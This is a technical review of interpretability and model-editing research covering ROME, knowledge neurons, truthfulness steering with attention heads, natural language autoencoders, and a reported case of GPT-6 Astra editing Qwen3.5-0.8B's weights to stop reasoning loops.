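Their toy network takes a number x, computes the three hidden activations (x, 0, x), and outputs 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃, which is x again. Only h₃ carries x to the output. h₁ varies with the input but has a weight of 0, and h₂ is always zero, though changing it would change the output.

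Suppose the input is 1, so the activations are (1, 0, 1), and we patch in the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on 5, where they are (5, 0, 5). The two runs differ by 4/√2 along this direction, so the patch adds (2, 2, 0) and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is 2·2 + 1 = 5, the same as for an input of 5. The patch produces this output by picking up the difference between the inputs from h₁ and using it to activate h₂, a normally dormant pathway. Someone who looked only at the output might wrongly conclude that the network represents its number in h₁ and h₂.

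An MLP layer has many directions like h₁. The matrix W₂ maps the hidden activations to a vector a quarter as long, so its null space, the set of directions it sends to zero, has at least three-quarters as many dimensions as the hidden layer. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues trained directions along which a patch from "The Colosseum is in" made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the part of each direction that lay in the null space. Replacing the layer's entire activation also did almost nothing, although it should have had a large effect if the layer had been supplying the city.

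They then connected this to ROME. A rank-one edit turns W₂ into W₂ + abᵀ, which adds (bᵀx)a to the layer's output for a hidden activation x. Subtracting (vᵀx)v from x, for a vector v of any length, changes the output by −(vᵀx)W₂v. The two changes match if W₂v points along a and −vᵀx is proportional to bᵀx. W₂ maps the null-space part of v to zero, so one can adjust that part to nearly meet the second condition without affecting the first. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, this intervention closely matched ROME in its rewrite scores and in how much it changed the layer's output overall. Without the null-space part, every rewrite score fell below 0.001.

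So a ROME edit can make a layer detect the Eiffel Tower from features it previously ignored, and write a vector it previously did not write. This requires an input that distinguishes the tower from other things, but the layer doesn't need to have stored the tower's location. Makelov and colleagues do not consider this a fault in ROME, since an edit is supposed to change the model. But an edit's success does not show that the fact was stored in that layer. Their evidence has gaps because the close match begins at layer 20, whereas Meng and colleagues edited layer 18, and because Makelov and colleagues did not compare the two interventions on paraphrases or related facts.

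Makelov and colleagues call directions like the one in the toy network an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They applied the null-space test to the toy network's h₃, which both sides accept as the activation that carries the number. Part of h₃'s direction, (0, 0, 1), also lies in the null space of the output weights. With that part removed, the patch changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, or 20 percent of the full effect. By the same arithmetic the suspect direction keeps 40 percent, so here the test removes more of the effect from the correct direction than from the suspect one.

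Wu and colleagues also object to an experiment in which GPT-2 has to work out which of two people received a bottle of milk. Patching MLP layers switched the name in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they count as a null result. Makelov and colleagues got a stronger result on the same task when they replaced the MLP weights with random matrices, which can't have stored anything, and found an even more effective direction. The reply by Wu and colleagues is a good reason to distrust the null-space test as a general way of separating real representations from false ones. But it doesn't undermine the link between patches and rank-one edits, and that link explains the results of Hase and colleagues.

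### Inside successful and failed edits

Tracing examines a model before anyone edits it. Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, examined models afterwards. For the output c of each attention and MLP layer, they computed

log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

This is how much more probable the answer y becomes when c is added to the residual stream h at the last token of the prompt. Each edited model was compared with the original, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method. The methods were MEMIT, ROME, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which only adds the new fact and some examples to the prompt.

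In GPT-2 XL, MEMIT changed MLP weights in layers 13 to 17. But when its edits succeeded, most of the support for the new answer at the last token came from attention in the middle and late layers, and the MLP layers contributed very little. Attention and MLP layers in the middle of the model reduced support for the old answer. The pattern was similar for the other methods and in LLaMA2-7B, although the MLP layers in LLaMA2-7B gave the new answer modest support.

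This fits the last step of the mechanism that Meng and colleagues proposed, in which attention copies the result to the end of the prompt. It also makes overriding easier to understand, since a new answer can take the same route from many starting points. But part of the finding follows from the method, because MEMIT computes its edit for the subject's last token, and only attention can move information from there to the end of the prompt. The suppression of the old answer is more informative, because an edit could have succeeded by raising the new answer alone. The comparison with failed edits describes what happens inside the model when an edit succeeds, but it doesn't explain why some facts are hard to edit.

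Cao and colleagues used the pattern to design a steering method, MEGA, which learns a map from the model's activations on the original prompts to its activations on prompts that yield the new answer. They applied it to different components and ranges of layers in GPT-2 XL, whose layers are numbered 0 to 47. The table gives edit success in percent for 120 edits.

| Steered layers | Attention output | Residual stream after attention | MLP output |
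|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 0–25 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 0.8 |
| 15–40 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 3.3 |
| 20–36 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 2.5 |
| 22–47 | 89.2 | 99.2 | 4.2 |
| 31–47 | 22.5 | 100.0 | 1.7 |

For these comparison edits, success depends heavily on where the model is steered. Steering the first 17 layers fails, and so does steering MLP outputs at any depth. (This doesn't contradict ROME, because MEGA learns from activations at the last token of the prompt, not at the subject.) But the table also shows that the analysis led Cao and colleagues to only one of several places that work equally well. Steering the residual stream works in every range that extends well into the second half of the model, and SAKE, an earlier method that steers only the final layer, reaches 99 percent.

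### Grammar neurons and relation words

Overriding explains how an edit can succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, but this explanation still assumes that some MLP layers store facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) dispute that assumption in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* They used Dai and colleagues' method for finding knowledge neurons in BERT to study grammar. The method identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". By several measures, grammar was as concentrated in a few neurons as facts were, and the neurons were in the same top layers. If such concentration proves that BERT stores facts in neurons, it also proves that BERT stores agreement between nouns and determiners in neurons.

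Setting the plural neuron to zero also made other plural words less probable, including some that were not used to find the neuron. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which can go with a singular noun but occurs more often with plural ones. Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar. Editing the grammar neurons also had a limited effect, reversing BERT's choice between the right and wrong form in at most 5.2 percent of cases.

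Niu and colleagues found that ROME's edits were similarly narrow. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed a sentence beginning with "Ottawa" by calling it the capital of Canada. After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues argue that MLP layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their examples are good evidence that ROME does not rewrite a fact as a person would understand it, but weaker evidence about what MLP layers store. An edit that only overrides the old fact for one wording of the subject would leave it in place for other wordings.

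In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) raised a different problem. They traced 1,207 statements with noise added to the words for the relation, such as "is in the city of", instead of to the subject. These traces pointed to higher MLP layers and to attention in the middle and upper layers. Both sets of traces can be correct if each shows where the model processes the words with noise added, but then neither locates the whole fact.

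Wei and colleagues also compared edits aimed at the relation with edits aimed at the entity. On GPT-J, ROME's relation edits scored 100 percent on tests of the relation and 30.95 percent on tests of the entity. Its entity edits scored 99.99 percent on the entity and 91.37 percent on the relation. They infer that models store entities and relations separately, again using the success of an edit as evidence of where knowledge is stored. The comparison also leaves out the unedited model, which might score about the same on the entity as a model after a relation edit, since five very different editors all scored between 22 and 28 percent on that test on GPT-2 XL.

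### Whether better localization would help

The results of Hase and colleagues refute the use of tracing to choose which MLP layer to edit for a particular fact, but they do not refute localization in general. Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information while it processes a prompt, which is a different question from where an edit is effective. Tracing also drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME does work better than at other tokens, though nobody had checked whether this holds for individual facts. Hase and colleagues tested only short English prompts on two models, the larger with 6 billion parameters.

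Hase and colleagues' result undermines the common practice of using a successful edit as evidence of where a fact is stored, since ROME succeeded at almost every layer. They add that understanding models better may not always help people change them. Niu and colleagues accept the tracing evidence but disagree with that conclusion. They blame the narrow focus on MLP weights, and expect that understanding the whole circuit, including attention, would give better control.

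Localization methods therefore need tests that do not depend on editing. Ju, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *KLoB*, propose three. A method should select the same parameters for different wordings of one fact. It should select more similar parameters for related facts than for unrelated ones. And for a string of random words, which expresses no fact, its scores should be more even across the model. The benchmark has 13,675, 9,548 and 25,470 examples for these tests. For the first two, the score is

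(overlap within the example − average overlap) / (1 − average overlap)

with negative values set to zero. If three wordings of a fact share 60 percent of their selected parameters, and the average overlap with other examples is 20 percent, the method scores 0.5. Ju and colleagues do not report how any existing method performs. Tracing might struggle with the first test, given the differences that Benz and colleagues found between wordings. A method could also pass all three and still be no help in choosing where to edit.

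In *Precise Localization of Memories*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that tracing is too coarse. Their editor, FiNE, selects individual neurons. It multiplies each neuron's activation at the last token of the prompt by the amount its value vector adds to the old answer's score, and keeps the neurons with the highest products. It leaves out the last few layers to protect the model's fluency. It then learns a change to each selected neuron's value vector by gradient descent.

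Pan and colleagues mainly criticise ROME and MEMIT for tying edits to the subject and neglecting the relation. After an edit that changes the host of the next Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, the model may also name Los Angeles as the previous host. CounterFact's prompts about neighbouring subjects don't reveal this, because they change the subject and keep the relation. In the test set Pan and colleagues used, about 99 percent of the specificity prompts keep the subject and change the relation. The table gives results for GPT-J. Its last row, from an earlier version of *Precise Localization of Memories*, gives the results when FiNE edited neurons chosen by the method of Dai and colleagues.

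| Editor | Edit success (%) | Specificity, first test (%) | Specificity, second test (%) | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.2 | 37.4 | 33.1 | 600.0 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 53.2 | 40.7 | 591.6 |
| FiNE | 99.8 | 84.2 | 54.2 | 545.7 |
| FiNE at knowledge neurons | 66.6 | 76.8 | 63.5 | 584.8 |

FiNE's specificity on the first test is more than twice ROME's, but its fluency is lower (the unedited model scores 612.3, and lower values mean more repetition). Pan and colleagues attribute the higher specificity to finer localization, but the position used for the edit may also explain it. ROME computes its key from the subject's name alone, so its edit takes effect at that name whatever the question is. FiNE picks neurons that are active at the end of the prompt, after the model has also processed the relation. Editing whole layers at that position might achieve much of the same specificity.

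The last row is better evidence that location matters. Only the method for choosing neurons differs, yet edit success falls from 99.8 to 66.6 percent. However, FiNE selects neurons for their direct effect on the answer's score, so editing them can change the answer easily whether or not they store the fact. A fairer test of storage would compare them with an equal number of other neurons that are just as active on the prompt and can change the output just as much.

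## Making a model truthful through randomly chosen parts

In 2025, Wang and Veitch made a similar comparison, using attention instead of MLP neurons and truthfulness instead of a single fact. A well-known edit had seemed to work only in certain parts of a model, and they asked whether a better edit would also work in randomly chosen parts.

### Shifting a few heads towards the truth

The edit is a steering method that Li, Patel and colleagues introduced in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023). It acts on attention heads, the units that work in parallel within each layer's attention part. LLaMA-7B, the model they studied most, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads. At every token, each head outputs 128 numbers. A matrix W multiplies the 4,096 numbers from one layer's heads, and attention adds the result to the residual stream.

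To find heads related to truthfulness, Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, each with several true and false answers. They ran the model on a question followed by an answer and recorded every head's output at the last token. For each head they trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the output's 128 numbers and predicts whether the answer is true. Many probes did no better than guessing, but the best was right 83.3 percent of the time on examples it wasn't trained on.

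The method keeps the heads with the most accurate probes. For each head, it averages the outputs over true answers and over false answers, then takes the direction θ from the false average to the true one. While the model writes an answer, the method adds ασθ to the head's output at every token, where σ is how much the head's outputs normally vary along θ and α sets the strength.

The main score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model that always replies "I have no comment" never makes a false statement. On Alpaca-7B, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, the edit raised this score from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. The next table gives results for LLaMA-7B, with the best strength found for each version.

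| Edit | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5 |
| Random directions | 31.2 |
| All heads | 35.4 |
| Heads with the best probes | 42.3 |

Li and colleagues concluded that a subset of heads seemed especially important for truthfulness, and editing every head worked less well than editing the selected ones. They made no claim about how the edits improved truthfulness.

Wang and Veitch first strengthened the case for those heads. They picked the 16 heads with the best probes in Alpaca-7B (Li and colleagues had used 48 in LLaMA-7B) and compared them with 16 random sets of 16 heads. They computed steering vectors for the random heads the same way and tried a range of strengths. The chosen heads did much better (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing the random heads often had no noticeable effect.

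But the recipe uses the same information to choose heads and to compute the edits. A probe is accurate when a head's outputs differ between true and false answers, and the steering vector is an estimate of that difference. Where the probe is inaccurate, the estimate may be mostly noise, and the recipe then adds a nearly arbitrary vector. So the edits at random heads may have failed because the vectors were bad, and better vectors might have worked at the same heads.

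### Searching for the best edit at a given place

To separate the place from the recipe, Wang and Veitch searched for the best possible edit at each place. They arranged TruthfulQA into pairs, each with a question x, a true answer y⁺ and a false answer y⁻, and trained on 6,560 of them with IPO, a method for teaching a model to prefer one answer to another. If π₀ gives an answer's probability before training and π its probability now, IPO minimizes the sum over all pairs of

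[ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) − 1/(2τ) ]²

The two logarithms measure how much training has raised the probability of each answer, and the objective is for the true answer's logarithm to exceed the false one's by a fixed target. With τ = 0.5 the target is 1, so the ratio of the true answer's probability to the false one's should grow by a factor of e, or about 2.7. With τ = 0.1 the target is 5, a factor of about 148. Because the target is finite, the objective does not favour widening the gap further once training reaches it, which helps preserve the rest of the model's behaviour. Wang and Veitch tried five values of τ between 0.1 and 0.5.

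They allowed only a rank-one change to W in each layer. If o is the vector of 4,096 head outputs, and a and b are the two vectors that training adjusts, the change has the form W b aᵀ, and its effect is

(W + W b aᵀ) o = W ( o + (aᵀo) b )

The left side is a weight edit, and the right side is an activation edit that adds b to the head outputs before W multiplies them. Inference-time intervention gives W(o + αθ), with the σ factors absorbed into θ. It differs formally only in that its strength α is constant, whereas aᵀo depends on the input. Li and colleagues point out that their activation edit can also be made a weight edit, by saving the constant vectors in the model as a bias term.

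This form makes it easy to confine an edit to chosen heads, because the vector b has 128 entries for each head, and setting a head's entries to zero leaves its output unchanged. To edit a single head, training adjusts 128 numbers in b and 4,096 in a.

The method Wang and Veitch describe restricts b but not a. Suppose a layer had two heads with one output each, and o = (2, 1), a = (0, 3) and b = (1, 0). Then aᵀo = 3, and the edited outputs are (5, 1). Only the first head's output changes, but the size of the change depends on the second head's output. An edit to a random head can therefore use information about truth from the other 31 heads in its layer, so the test shows more clearly where an edit can act than where its information comes from. Keeping the edit's strength constant would have ruled this out. Wang and Veitch mention that option, but chose the input-dependent version because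 it comes closer to the best possible edit. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) examines the same correspondence more generally, and finds that what an added vector can achieve may depend on which activations are used to compute it.

### Random heads and single heads

Wang and Veitch first trained the edit on all heads in every layer to see how much improvement was possible. They call this aligning the full model, although it makes only a rank-one change to each attention output matrix. The edited model scored nearly perfectly on truthfulness and informativeness combined, far better than with inference-time intervention. This contradicts the earlier finding that editing all heads brings no extra benefit. That finding must have been due to the editing method used.

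Trained edits at the 16 heads with the best probes did about as well as this. Trained edits at the random heads were often just as good, even though the original recipe had mostly failed at those same heads. Without this comparison, the result at the 16 heads would have looked like excellent evidence that truthfulness is located there.

Editing sixteen heads might be enough to produce almost any behaviour, so Wang and Veitch then picked 24 heads at random and trained a separate edit on each. Five of these single-head edits worked as well as the edit on all heads, and none of those five heads had an accurate probe.

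If those 24 heads are typical, about 200 of the 1,024 would each be enough alone, although the sample is so small that the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 95 to 415. With 200 such heads, about 98 percent of random sets of 16 would include at least one, which would explain why the random sets did so well. But 19 of the 24 heads fell short, so the heads are not interchangeable. The location of an edit does seem to matter, but the probes did not identify the best locations.

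### Why the chosen heads looked special

The chosen heads had looked special because the original method worked poorly at other heads. Trained edits often succeed at random heads too, so success at the chosen heads is hardly evidence of where truthfulness is located.

Researchers still make comparisons with this weakness. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) reports that steering random activations instead of the chosen ones lowers average accuracy on Gemma2-9B from 83.96 to 79.08 percent when the rest of the method is unchanged. This is a good reason to use the chosen activations with this method, but it does not show that a method designed for other activations would do worse, or that the model stores the relevant ability in the chosen ones.

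A defender of the chosen heads could reply that trained edits make the test too easy, because training can build a new route to the desired output through a part of the model that normally has nothing to do with it, as Makelov and colleagues showed for rank-one edits to MLP layers. The original vectors come from differences that already exist in the model's activations, so their success may reveal more about what the model represents. This is a fair point about where information about truth can be read, but the probes already provide evidence of that, and the edit adds little to it. Neither result shows that the model normally uses those heads to determine what it writes. Showing that would require a disabling test like the one Barez and colleagues recommend.

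Wang and Veitch distinguish several meanings of "localization". The weakest is that an edit at a place can change the behaviour, which any successful edit proves. The strongest is that the place is unique or at least necessary, which would have to be true for someone to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads. There may be useful meanings in between, but they see none compatible with a random place working equally well.

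The chosen heads kept an advantage only on multiple-choice questions, which are scored by comparing the probabilities of given answers. Trained edits at these heads did slightly better than at random heads, but the gap was smaller than with the original recipe. Wang and Veitch suggest that the chosen heads may have more to do with what the model "knows" than with what it writes, but they do not regard this as rigorous evidence.

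They tested one behaviour on one 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and trained and evaluated their edits on TruthfulQA. Training may have mainly taught the model to answer in the cautious style of the benchmark's true answers, which would make it less surprising that one head was enough. Li and colleagues did find small gains on other question sets, for example from 35.7 to 40.2 percent on MMLU, a broad knowledge test.

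Other models could also give different results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares tracing with fact edits in two models that fill in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. Across layers, the correlation between tracing scores and edit success was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, because edits to Dream kept working in layers where the tracing scores had already declined. The Alpaca example therefore doesn't prove that localization always fails, though even a
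correlation as high as LLaDA's isn't proof that the traced layers store the facts. *LACUNA* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing where a model will store certain knowledge before training it on the data, so that researchers can check a localization method against a known location.

### Editing a description and rebuilding the activation

Wang and Veitch let training find any vector that worked, so the vector's success revealed little about what it represented in the model. An edit can be more informative if someone has to specify its meaning first. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) describes a method that makes this possible.

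A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. The verbalizer is a copy of the model under study. It receives one activation in place of a token and writes a description of a few paragraphs. The reconstructor is a copy of the model's layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads only the description and outputs a vector. The researchers first train both models on summaries written by Claude, then train them together to reduce the squared distance between this vector and the original activation. For three Claude models, the reconstructed vectors accounted for 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

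To edit an activation, they change some words in its description, have the reconstructor turn both versions into vectors, and subtract one from the other. They add this difference, Δ, to the original activation h:

h → h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

Asked to complete a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the line break already mentioned rabbits. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in that description, and added the resulting vector at the line break only. The edit succeeded about half the time, with "mouse" and "house" as the most common endings, but some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier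 research had found that the model plans rhymes.

Since the word "mouse" was in the edited description, the vector might only have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed the description so that even numbers were penalized, and added the vector at the last character of the formula. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector, although the edit contained no request for an odd number. However, the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it reliably through Anthropic's public interface.

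They interpret this as evidence that the description captured a belief the model held before choosing a number. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) offers a weaker reading, in which the vector carries the content of the edit and acts much like a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized. The state it changes could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs. The experiment shows that this state affects the choice, but it doesn't show which of the three it is.

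Vitenko (2026) ran a larger test in *VERS* on Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that reasons in writing before it answers. The last paragraph of each description predicts what the model will write next. Vitenko replaced that paragraph with one of two fixed predictions, that the model would doubt its work or that it would continue, and added the vector once, at the end of a paragraph of reasoning. The table shows how often the model began its next paragraph by expressing doubt.

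| Added vector | Where the model had originally continued | Where it had originally written "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit towards doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit towards continuing | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random, same length | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Both edits changed the behaviour in the direction their words described. Vitenko then averaged the "continue" edits from 35 points in one piece of reasoning into a single vector and added it at paragraph breaks. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, this shortened the output by 45.8 percent and lowered accuracy by 0.82 percentage points. On competition problems, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points across four model sizes, perhaps because the edit also removed checks the model needed.

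These experiments provide a kind of evidence missing from the trained edits at random heads. Nobody optimized the vectors to produce odd numbers or shorter reasoning, so the researchers' predictions could have been wrong. Their success supports the claim that the reconstructor turns words into directions with roughly the corresponding effect on the model. It supports the claim about location much less, because a random vector at the same token tests only the direction of an edit. Testing the location would require equally good edits at other tokens and layers.

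Successful edits also do not show that the original descriptions were true. As Šekrst and Geld argue, training rewards a description for identifying an activation, not for explaining correctly what it does. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, one trained from ordinary summaries and the other from deliberately false ones. The second accounted for 68 percent of the variance, compared with 70 percent for the first, even though 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible given the text. Many of its descriptions may still have contained enough to identify the activation, since the false summaries usually quoted the last word correctly.

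Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the verbalizer invents details, and recommend looking for recurring themes and checking them by other means. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that the standard training makes descriptions more useful for predicting behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested such descriptions on ordinary prompts. They gave an AI agent access to the descriptions and asked it whether a particular change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. The agent did no better than with the transcript alone. When a change did alter the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly identified the cause in only 0.6 percent of cases.

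Vitenko's edits worked even though the autoencoder accounted for only about 30 percent of the variance in activations from reasoning. Vitenko did not test whether hand-written text not based on a description of an activation would produce an equally effective vector. If it did, the reconstructor would still be a convenient way to turn words into steering vectors, but a successful edit would not be evidence that the verbalizer had described the model's state correctly.

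## GPT-6 Astra edits a small model that gets stuck in loops

Vitenko's steering shortened the reasoning of one small Qwen model. Another, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has a thinking mode in which it writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it tends to repeat the same few lines until it runs out of tokens. On MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, 93 percent of its answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and it scored 7.9 percent.

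In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues at MIT reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had raised this score to 48.1 percent by changing 0.016 percent of the smaller model's weights. They call the approach weight-space programming. They say Astra reads and writes weights "natively", meaning that it reasons about what each part of a network computes and changes the weights accordingly. They expect language models to take over work that training algorithms do today.

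Other researchers reproduced the result within weeks, so the gain is real. They disagree about how Astra achieved it and whether the edit did more than help the model finish.

### From eight short texts to 128 columns

Takehi and colleagues gave Astra a Python session with Qwen's weights loaded and asked it to make the model better at mathematics. Astra could run the model 50 times, on batches of practice problems or on its own texts, but it could not compute gradients or write a training loop. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) notes that the prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but did not suggest a remedy.

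Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, explains the edit step by step:

1. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a piece of productive reasoning and a looping version of the same reasoning.
2. It ran all eight texts through the model and recorded the residual stream at every token, at one layer. It subtracted the average over the productive texts from the average over the looping ones and scaled the difference to length 1. This gives a direction u, in which the residual stream tends to shift when the model loops.
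3. In layers 15 and 19 of the model's 24, it changed the MLP matrix W₂, in which column w_j is the value vector of neuron j, scaled at each token by the activation h_j. Astra replaced each chosen column as follows:

w_j → w_j − α(uᵀw_j)u

The number uᵀw_j is the column's component along u. If it is 0.2, α = 1 reduces it to zero and α = 6 changes it to −1.0, which makes the neuron's contribution along u five times as large, with the opposite sign. The part of the column orthogonal to u stays the same. Since the change to each column is a multiple of u, this is a rank-one edit like ROME's.

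Astra tested several versions, each on a fresh batch of training problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| Random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, α = 6 | 55% |

GPT-6 Astra kept the last version, which edits only the 64 columns in each layer that write most along u on looping text, for a total of 131,072 weights (2 × 64 × 1,024). Finding u took 15 minutes, and choosing the columns and α took about eight hours.

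Editing along a random direction instead of u worked poorly, which supports the choice of u. But the columns probably have a smaller component along a random direction than along u. If so, the same formula changes the weights less, which may partly explain the poor result. Both edits changed the same layers, so the comparison doesn't test whether layers 15 and 19 are special.

The finished edit also helped on other tests. The score on GSM8K rose from 13.8 to 67.1 percent, and the score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21.0 to 62.3 percent. The share of MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit fell from 93 to 33.1 percent. Barry tested the same edited weights on MATH-500 and measured a score of 50.9 percent, and Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) measured 51.7 percent in *Steering Out of the Loop*.

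Finding such an edit is less reliable than applying it. Takehi and colleagues ran Astra once for each budget of test runs, and Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming* that more test runs did not always help. With 25 test runs instead of 50, the edited model scored only 14.1 percent on MATH-500, and its IFEval score was lower than with 10.

Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, had Astra search three times for an edit that would improve the same model at mathematics. The edits gained 29.45, 5.00 and 27.30 percentage points. All three changed the MLP output matrix of layer 23, which the MIT edit had not changed. The best edit altered 1,023 numbers in a single column, and the worst altered more than a million.

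### What Astra read, and what it had to run

*Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* also describes Astra's experiments on much smaller networks. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, objects that these used a different technique from the Qwen edit, and that a reader could easily assume Astra had repaired Qwen just by looking at its weights. The table lists what Astra had available in each case.

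| Task | Weights in the network | What Astra used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 17,000 | Raw weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape an image generator draws | 24,000 | Raw weights | 3 of 3 |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | 172,000 | Raw weights and one recorded failure | 0% to 100% success |
| Write networks for three simple games | 20,000 | Its own reasoning | Beat networks trained for 100 million steps |
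| Write a network for 9×9 Go | 1.5 million | Python, with up to 50 test runs | Beat small trained networks |
| Name the language of a small text model | 7.2 million | Python | 3 of 3 |
| Pick out a sycophantic Gemma 3 | 270 million | Python | Failed |
| The same, with attention patterns | 270 million | Python and up to 16 texts | 3 of 3 |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 800 million | Python and 50 test runs | 7.9% to 48.1% |
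| Improve Gemma 3 at mathematics | 270 million | Python and 50 test runs | Failed |

Astra therefore worked from raw weights alone, or almost alone, only on the three smallest trained networks. Its strongest result on these was repairing the car's controller: it changed 3.5 percent of the weights in one attempt, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

Naming the games was easier than it sounds, because Takehi and colleagues had labelled the inputs with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to show which squares of the grid the first layer responds to. In Breakout, the agent's squares form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves. The ability isn't unique to Astra, since Willison (2026) repeated one of these tests with a much smaller model in *Qwen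 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) tried a different model on networks without such labels and concluded that the model relied on "local arithmetic plus priors" more than on following a computation through the weights.

Astra used a different skill to write networks from scratch. For Breakout, it designed a program that computes where the ball will land and moves the paddle there, then turned the program into weights. Maier considers this a genuine capability, but it doesn't require understanding trained weights.

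The closest test of that understanding used Gemma 3, a small language model from Google. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra which of two versions was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Astra failed in all four attempts when it had only the weights. When it could also see attention patterns on texts it had chosen, it was right for all three pairs, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

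These experiments suggest that Astra can read some very small networks directly, but they don't show that it can find a behavioural fault in a language model without running the model. The Qwen edit is weak evidence of native reading because u came from activations, which required running the model. The edit can fairly be called native writing in the sense that Astra computed the new weights itself, without using an optimizer to search for them.

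Goedecke adds that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps: write looping and non-looping texts, compare the activations, and reduce the weights responsible for the looping. Honnibal agrees that a human engineer could have done it, but says that AI models from a year or two earlier would have failed at every task in the table.

### Steering, with the strength chosen by a linear program

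Wang and colleagues argue that Astra used a known technique, activation steering, and happened to store it in the weights. At each token, the edit adds this vector to the output of an edited layer:

−α · (sum of h_j·uᵀw_j over the 64 edited columns) · u

Every rank-one edit is algebraically equivalent to steering with a strength that depends on the input. Wang and colleagues predicted from this that a better rule for setting the strength would improve the result even with u unchanged. They trained a vector to set the strength, and the result improved.

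To see how much the edit's strength varies, *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) measured how much the 64 columns write along u in the unedited model. In layer 15 the average was 0.098 on looping text and 0.063 on reasoning that finishes, and in layer 19 it was 0.129 and 0.091. The edit therefore pushes harder against loops, but it still pushes about two-thirds as hard on reasoning that needs no correction.

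Barry set out to make the push more selective. Writing v_j for the multiple of u added to column j, the push at a token is the sum of v_j·h_j, which is linear in v. Choosing v then becomes a linear program, a standard type of optimization problem:

minimize the sum of |v_j|
subject to v·h ≤ −δ at looping tokens and |v·h| ≤ ε at productive tokens

The constraints require a push of at least δ away from u during a loop and almost no push otherwise. Suppose there are only two neurons, with activations (2, 1) at a looping token and (0, 1) at a productive one, and let δ = 1 and ε = 0. The solution is v = (−0.5, 0), which edits only the first neuron, the one that is inactive at the productive token. Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to leave most entries at exactly zero, so the program determines which columns to edit as well as how much to change them. With real activations, no v meets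 every constraint, so Barry's version penalizes violations instead.

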